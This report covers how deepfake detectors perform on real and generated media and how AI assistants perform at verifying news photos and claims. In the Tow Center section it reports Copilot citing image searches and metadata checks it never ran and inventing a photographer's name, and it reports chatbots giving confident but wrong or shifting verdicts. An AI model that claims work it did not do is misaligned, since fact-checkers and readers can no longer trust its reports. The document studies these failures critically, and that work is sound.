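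*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of American political incidents, whose labels fact-checkers or news media had confirmed. The set includes genuine items that somebody had called deepfakes. The best detector from a university or government reached an AUC of 75% for images and 74% for videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but every kind performed poorly, particularly on video. Adjusting the threshold for calling an item fake helped, though few ordinary users would know how.

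### Video from recent generators

For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking. They tested nine detectors on these clips and 271 real ones. The detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces, had AUCs of 76% to 94% on another set of face manipulations but 44% to 70% on the new clips. One detector reached 93% on clips that Wan 2.2 had made from text but only 27% on clips from Google's Veo 3.1, which means it usually rated real clips as more likely to be fake than Veo's.

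Liang and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that are closer to the hoaxes editors and emergency services face. They gathered 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events, then gave nine generators the first frame and a written description of each clip. The generators produced 16,056 fakes. Someone probably made the false Jiangsu bridge video in much the same way. The average AUC of seven conventional detectors ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the generator.

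Even these averages overstate how useful the detectors would be in a newsroom. When the threshold was set so that they wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine clips, they caught on average 6.7% of the fakes from open-source generators and 4.4% of those from commercial ones. Flagging 5% of clips at random would have caught about 5% of the fakes.

Neither test covered commercial detection products. The commercial models in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were versions from December 2024, older than any of the generators in DF26. The current versions' accuracy on video from those generators could be higher or lower than those figures.

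### How well people do unaided

Shykula and colleagues cite a review of 56 studies that found people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated video was close to chance. In their own experiment, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched short clips without sound. They correctly identified 52.6% of the new fakes and 76.0% of the real clips.

The viewers called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, but only 24.0% of the real ones. If they had been guessing, they would have called both kinds fake equally often. One viewer's judgment that a clip is fake therefore has a likelihood ratio of 52.6 ÷ 24.0, or about 2.2, in favor of its being fake, so it counts as evidence but is much too weak to act on alone.

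Results varied greatly by generator. The volunteers recognized 77% of Grok Imagine clips as fake, but only 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from a real first frame. They also called 24% of real clips fake, so they effectively could not tell these LTX clips from real ones. Three of the detectors still had AUCs of 80% to 84% on the same LTX clips, so the software picked up traces that the volunteers missed.

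Liang and colleagues had 20 reviewers judge clips of crisis footage as real, generated or uncertain. The reviewers labeled 60% of the fakes and 23% of the real clips as generated. They recognized only 41% of the fakes made with Seedance 2.0, a recent commercial generator. A set of 633 fakes fooled all five reviewers who saw them.

*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) found that people who combined what they saw, heard and already knew were better at recognizing real videos, but hardly any better at spotting deepfakes. These viewers judged each clip in isolation. Someone who can search for an earlier copy of a clip, or call the fire department about a fire it shows, can get far better evidence than the clip's appearance.

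### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake videos and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones (*false positives*). If a newsroom runs 1,000 videos through it and 50 are fake, it flags 45 fakes and about 48 genuine videos, so about half its flags are wrong. If 500 are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 25 genuine videos, so about 95% of its flags are right.

The table adds a detector that has the same 5% false positive rate but catches only 4.4% of fakes, the average detection rate Liang and colleagues measured for commercial generators.

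| Share of fakes caught | Fakes among 1,000 videos | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 4.4% | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| 4.4% | 500 | 22 | 25 | 47% |

An alarm from the better detector has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90 ÷ 5) in both of its rows, and only the starting odds differ. An alarm from the worse detector has a ratio of about 0.9, so an editor should ignore it.

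A newsroom can make a detector's alarms more reliable by choosing which videos to check. Videos from its own camera crews are nearly all genuine, so most alarms on them would be false. Anonymous clips that reporters already find suspicious are much more likely to be fake, so an alarm on one of them is more likely to be correct.

Some products raise few false alarms but miss more fakes as a result. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, where most of the images were fake, the best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 1% of genuine images. At the same rates, if only 50 of 1,000 images were fake, about three-quarters of the images it flagged would be fake.

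A percentage score is easy to misread for the same reason. Hive gave the bear cub video a score of 92.7%. If a tool's developers had calibrated such a score on a set that was half fake, a clip with the same score from a source where only 5% of clips are fake would have about a 40% chance of being fake.

### The cases that reach WITNESS

WITNESS has run a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers send it suspicious files, and specialists in media forensics examine them.

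Of the cases in its first two years, 64% were audio recordings, 31% were videos and 5% were images, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*. The cases came in similar numbers from Africa, Asia and Europe, and 14% came from Latin America.

Some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases sent to the force. The figure is not an error rate for ordinary files, because people presumably send the force files they cannot judge themselves. WITNESS (2025) describes one video in which a person spoke directly to the camera with no background noise. The tools are highly accurate in these conditions, but WITNESS adds that such files are the exception.

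Many of the failures came from poor-quality files. A recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales had lost quality because someone had played it on one device and recorded it on another. In June 2025 the force received a clip of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran that someone had made by filming a monitor that was showing security camera footage. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, point out that such clips are also difficult because many detectors analyze faces and are of little use for explosions and fires.

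Detectors can also fail on languages and formats missing from their training data. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a leaked recording in which a former Cambodian prime minister seemed to order an assassination. Some tools could not analyze it because they did not support Khmer. Tools also failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, a kind of audio that their developers had not trained them on. A detector trained on clear recordings of English speech has little basis for judging either. Human experts who don't know the language may be unable to catch a tool's mistakes, whereas in the Morales case a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that the recording was authentic.

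Detectors can also mistake ordinary editing for deception. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video offered as evidence against protesters because the video contained blurred areas and a red circle. Experts explained that these were normal annotations. A court that had seen only the tool's score might have rejected genuine footage.

### When the tools disagree

Public detectors gave conflicting results for a picture that seemed to show Mexico's then president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, with the drug lord known as El Chapo. More advanced tools settled the question, but few local journalists have access to them. The force's tools also gave conflicting results for a picture of a wounded Ukrainian soldier supposedly giving a Nazi salute, so its analysts had to trace related accounts and look for similar images.

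When detectors disagree, checking what each one was built to examine is more useful than counting votes. A face-swap detector that finds nothing in a video of an explosion gives no reason to think the video is genuine. Vote counts are also unreliable because two products trained on the same collection of fakes will tend to miss fakes from the same new generator, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent detectors.

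In a third of the cases, the force's experts also used methods other than AI detection, including checks of metadata and the history of related accounts. Roca and colleagues' test set includes some of the force's files, labeled "likely manipulated", "likely authentic" or "inconsistent". Files were labeled "inconsistent" when the experts could not reach a conclusion, and a newsroom would benefit from keeping such a category instead of forcing every score into a yes or no.

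Sometimes the scene in a video is better evidence than any detector's score. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his campaign promises as a deepfake, the force's analysts could point to several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign language interpreter. Consistent views from several angles are easier to fake now, so investigators should also look for people who were in the crowd.

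WITNESS turned its experience into TRIED, a framework for judging whether a detection tool is fit for use. It asks about six things:

- how the tool performs on compressed and noisy files
- whether it explains its results and limits
- whether the intended users can afford and operate it
- how it treats different languages and skin tones
- how often its makers update and retest it
- how it fits with other methods of verification

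The framework doesn't rank products by accuracy, so a buyer would still need test results. But its questions would help the buyer find faults that don't show up in an average score. For example, a tool that is 95% accurate overall may be useless for the one language a newsroom works in.

### Whether detection is bound to lose

The title of *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) sums up a common view, and OpenAI's policy lawyer made a similar prediction to the federal rules committee. A mathematical argument supports this view. If generated and real videos become so alike that their statistical distributions overlap by 90%, the share of fakes a detector catches can exceed the share of genuine videos it wrongly flags by at most 10 percentage points. With 5% false positives, even the best possible detector that analyzes pixels could catch no more than 15% of fakes. A hoaxer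 can also test a fake on public detectors and post only a version that passes.

Forensic researchers have replied that current generators are still far from that limit. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from a single open-source generator. Its AUC rose from 67% to 97% on Grok Imagine and from 77% to 96% on Veo 3.1, although it had not been trained on either. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from old training data. But the retraining did not improve its results on Kling, and retraining on a different generator lowered its average score. Roca and colleagues report that detectors also need training on a wide range of generators to perform consistently well. They plan to keep adding new generators to their test set, which developers may use to evaluate a detector but not to train it. The set includes 250 images altered to fool detectors, because an attack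 designed for one detector often works partly on others.

Another approach is to learn how a particular person speaks instead of learning the errors each generator makes. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) models how a person's facial expressions match their speech and checks whether a new video fits that pattern. On Sora 2 videos of three well-known people, it had an average AUC of 94%, while earlier detectors failed. In separate tests, it also performed well on compressed video. The method could protect a president or celebrity with hours of authentic footage online, but it cannot help verify a video of an unknown witness or of a missile strike where no face is visible.

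Probably nobody will build a detector that works permanently on every file, but the retraining results show that an up-to-date one can still be useful, especially on a file close to the original. A hoaxer also cannot improve a fake after posting it, so an investigator who has kept a good copy can test it again with next year's detector. Retesting may help a war crimes prosecutor, but it is too late for a railway controller deciding whether to stop the next train.

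## AI assistants used to check the news

A dedicated detector gives an investigator little more than a score. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok can also suggest where a picture was taken, translate the signs in it and search the web for other reports. Professional investigators use these assistants mainly to find leads. Members of the public more often ask whether something is real, and the answers have been much less reliable when the question is about a picture or video.

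### Finding where a picture was taken

In April 2025, Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat wrote that AI models had improved dramatically at geolocation since 2023. He compared them to an electric whisk, which does a hand whisk's job faster but still leaves the cook to check the result (quoted in Willison 2025).

That June, Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests on 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, which came from every continent and ranged from city streets to remote countryside. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did best, but Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, beat most of the other models. Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the trial with 24 models and 20 of the photographs, according to its *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. It scored each answer from 0 for no attempt to 10 for the right neighborhood, trail or landmark.

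Those scores are now out of date, but the trial also showed that a newer model can be worse than an older one. GPT-5 ranked below o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn, while Google's AI Mode came first. One photograph showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Many older models had placed it in Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 placed it in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

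In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested that claim for Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* They found big improvements but concluded that humans remain key.

*Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for slightly older models, tested on 2,524 street photographs linked to places where people had checked in on the app Foursquare. The table shows how often each system's answer fell within a given distance of the right place.

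| System | 500 m | 2 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5% | 13% | 39% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 17% | 58% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 15% | 23% | 55% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with added checks | 17% | 27% | 60% | 86% |

In the last row, the model first outputs up to three candidate places and a list of uncertainties. Fixed rules then determine which checks to run, such as reading the script on street signs, searching the web for the scene, or comparing the place with map data on elevation, water and nearby businesses. Each result raises or lowers a candidate's score or moves its location, and a severe contradiction eliminates the candidate. These checks raised the share of answers within 25 km from 45% to 63% on a second set of pictures, but by only about one percentage point on a third.

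An answer accurate to within 25 km narrows the search to about 2,000 square kilometers, roughly 1/76,000 of the Earth's land. That would help greatly with a picture from an unknown country, but much less with a missile video that everyone agrees shows Tel Aviv, where the investigator needs to find the street. The researchers also chose photographs with clear clues, which many night videos lack.

*GeoAgent* (2026) tested models on street-level views. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city half the time, while the human reference had a median error of 996 km. A professional with maps and several hours should do far better than that, so the result doesn't show that the model could replace one. Gemini's mean error was more than 900 km, so the half of its answers that missed by more than 5 km must have been off by about 1,800 km or more on average.

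### Transcripts, archives and earlier fact-checks

Reporters also use AI to get through large amounts of data, as Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* notes. A speech program can turn hours of video into a searchable transcript, and a translation program lets an English-speaking reporter search Farsi posts for people who heard an explosion. She can then check the AI's output by playing the relevant few seconds of video or asking a Farsi speaker to read one post. Skipping this check leads to errors like the crime app's false report of a shooting.

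Programs that search video archives or match new claims to earlier fact-checks commonly use *embeddings*. A neural network turns each sentence or video frame into a list of numbers, and items with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares two lists, **a** and **b**, by calculating

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

This gives 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), a close match, and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more. A fact-checker can use this method to find an earlier check of the same claim in different words or another language. That might have saved work for some of the five teams that examined the false radar picture. But "Iran destroyed the radar" and "Iran did not destroy the radar" may get very similar lists, so someone still has to read the match.

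*Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) tested how well AI can sort text, using a Claude model to label more than 30,000 of Grok's replies to X users as true, false, mixed or declined. On a sample of 100 replies, two human coders agreed with each other 84% of the time, and each agreed with Claude 74% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over what counted as mixed. When Claude and a human both chose true or false, they agreed at least 96% of the time. At 30 seconds a reply, one person would have needed about 250 hours to sort all 30,000 replies. Claude's labels are accurate enough to estimate how often Grok confirms a post, but an editor interested in a particular reply should read it.

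Some assistants act as research systems, which search the web, read what they find and write a report for or against a claim. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search-based model judge the posts that Grok had assessed in 600 replies. When Perplexity's model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This is only moderate evidence that either system is accurate, since both may have relied on the same web pages.

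Geolocation tests measure an AI assistant's accuracy, so they don't show how much time it saves an investigator. That depends on how long she takes to reject its wrong answers.

### Ten news photographs and thirty news questions

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten photographs of news events by professional photojournalists. It asked them whether each photo was real and what its location, date and source were. A fact-checker could find those details fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers had the location, date and photographer all correct. GPT-5, then new, did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct.

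Every chatbot called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated. The worst, o4-mini-high, did so for six of the ten. It had won Bellingcat's first geolocation trial, so its skill at recognizing places did not carry over to judging authenticity.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC of how AI assistants answer written questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant problems with sourcing were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. In the BBC's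 own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, although the figure was for assistants that were a year old. By then, 10% of respondents to a large international survey were using chatbots for news.

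Newer tests with written questions have been more favorable. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the falsehoods (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

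For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and in a few cases contradicted their earlier answers.

### Grok and pictures of breaking news

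Anyone on X can ask Grok about a post by replying to it, and other users can see the answer. During the Iran war, Grok called the fake Tel Aviv video real and the genuine Minab picture old. RTÉ reports that it also said a real video from Tehran was from Italy because it "clearly shows Italian tricolor flags". The Iranian and Italian flags are both green, white and red.

These cases don't show how often Grok is wrong, but Maldita.es' *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026) measured its accuracy in a sample of replies. Spanish fact-checkers and the University of Jaén asked Grok 278 times whether viral posts about the 2026 World Cup were real, and it answered 107 times. They added 210 of its replies to other users and compared all 317 with their own published fact-checks. Grok was right in 60% of the replies, wrong in 27% and partly right in 13%.

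Grok was right in 69 of 72 replies about written claims (96%), but in only 121 of 245 about pictures and videos (49%). Its most common error was failing to detect altered or AI-generated pictures. It also gave different verdicts on the same item when no new information had emerged.

Other assistants make similar mistakes. From February 2026, just before publishing each fact check, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a question about the claim. Full Fact (2026) lists 39 major errors from the first five months. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Another Gemini model labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

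Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its count. OpenAI objected that the testers used a channel for software developers and gave the models links to posts instead of the pictures. Google said some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Both objections are reasonable, but Google retested after Full Fact had contacted it, when published fact-checks were available. Maldita.es avoided the problem of the developer channel by testing Grok on X, where the public uses it.

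Assistants can also give conflicting answers about the same picture. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photograph, while Copilot answered that the evidence was insufficient.

### Why the answers go wrong

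A reverse image search compares a picture's colors, shapes and textures with those of pictures in a database. The chatbots in the Tow Center's test mostly turned the picture into a written description and searched for that text. One of them confused a kitchen in Morocco after an earthquake with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because its description, "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen", fit both.

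An early mistake can spoil the rest of an assistant's answer. Perplexity correctly identified Valencia as the location of a flood photograph, partly from a Spanish license plate and the muddy brown water. Grok picked out many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and answered Venice, Italy.

An assistant that searches the web may find only the hoax. One Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. In the Minab case, Grok accepted messages from accounts that gave no evidence. In the first hour after a hoax appears, an assistant may find little except copies of it and mistake them for independent reports.

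Assistants also struggle with events that happened after their training. Most of those in the Tow Center's test recognized the Vatican but mistook the new pope, Leo XIV, for one of his predecessors. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

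Some of the chatbots Full Fact tested gave corrected answers once its articles were online, often citing them. Maldita.es found no noticeable improvement in Grok's answers after publishing its own fact-checks. An assistant that relies on a published fact-check is of little use to the fact-checkers who have to write it.

An assistant's tone is also an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct. The assistants the EBU tested refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot placed a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow and named the photographer as John Smith. It cited image searches and metadata checks that it had not carried out, while other chatbots hedged when their answers were correct.

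GPT-5 made a subtler error about a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza. It called the picture AI-generated because it had found no copy from a news outlet, and such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press. In fact, the picture had been widely published. GPT-5's argument from silence would have been good if its search reliably found published pictures.

### The chatbot and the Lancaster bridge

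A BBC journalist ran the fake picture of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster through a chatbot, which pointed out places that someone might have altered. This was a useful lead because the journalist could compare the stonework in those places with an older photograph of the bridge.

A chatbot's verdict on whether a picture is genuine is weak evidence. AFP (2025) describes a protest image that Gemini generated and then identified as genuine. Chatbots also find signs of AI in real photographs. In the Tow Center's small sample, o4-mini-high called 60% of genuine pictures fake. If a chatbot with that error rate recognized 80% of fakes, its verdict of "fake" would have a likelihood ratio of only 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3.

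Even a correct answer would not have shown that the bridge was safe. The BBC reporter who went to look at the bridge had much better evidence of its safety.

### When an unreliable answer is still useful

A proposed location can be wrong most of the time and still save work. Suppose that it is right with probability *p*, that checking it takes *c* minutes, and that a correct proposal saves *T* minutes of searching. Using the assistant saves time on average when

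*p* × *T* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ *T*

If finding the place by hand takes three hours and checking a proposal takes ten minutes (both invented figures), the assistant saves time on average if it is right more than about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 2 km for 17% of the street photographs. If that were close enough for an investigator to finish the job quickly, the assistant would save her about 20 minutes a picture on average, even with five of every six proposals wrong. She could reject Scheveningen, for instance, as soon as she saw that its Ferris wheel stands on a pier and not behind dunes.

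Checking a bare verdict of "real" or "fake" takes much longer, because the investigator has to trace the earliest copy, work out the place and time, and look for other evidence. She would have to do all of this without the verdict too, so *c* in the formula is as large as *T*, and the verdict saves no time however accurate it is.

She could accept the verdict without checking it, but then her conclusion would depend on the assistant's accuracy. If an assistant called 90% of genuine pictures and 50% of fakes real, again with invented figures, a verdict of "real" would have a likelihood ratio of 1.8. That would raise the probability that a picture is genuine from 50% to only 64%.

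The results for written claims are the main evidence against dismissing bare verdicts. If Grok were right 96% of the time about both true and false claims, its verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 24 and would be useful even unchecked. But that percentage comes from only 72 replies about one sporting event. Wack and Warren cite a study of 188 posts in which an older version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 58% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, which was only 59% of the time.

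AI assistants' verdicts on written claims may also fill a gap left by X's Community Notes, which can warn that a post is misleading but does not display notes confirming that a post is true. Only about 5% of the questions Grok answered were about whether a picture or video was authentic. When Grok rated the posts that users questioned as true or false, it rated 51% of them true. A reliable assistant could therefore help people who doubt something true, as well as those who believe something false.

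A chatbot's answer that can be checked helps only people who check it. When Full Fact asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT replied that it matched footage of a fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv, which an Israeli outlet had posted on October 26, 2024. A professional could look for that footage and find that it did not match, but the street name and date might make the answer more convincing to other readers. Mike Caulfield, who studies online information, told CJR that people without some expertise can't tell when a chatbot is "just making stuff up".

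Tal Hagin, the open-source analyst, advised PolitiFact's readers to check the sources a chatbot gives and never to rely on its summary alone. Grok often gives no source that readers can check. Wack and Warren found a link or a named source in only 30% of its answers, and vague references to reports or searches in another 60%. Grok replied to 41 of the 278 requests Maldita.es made for its sources.
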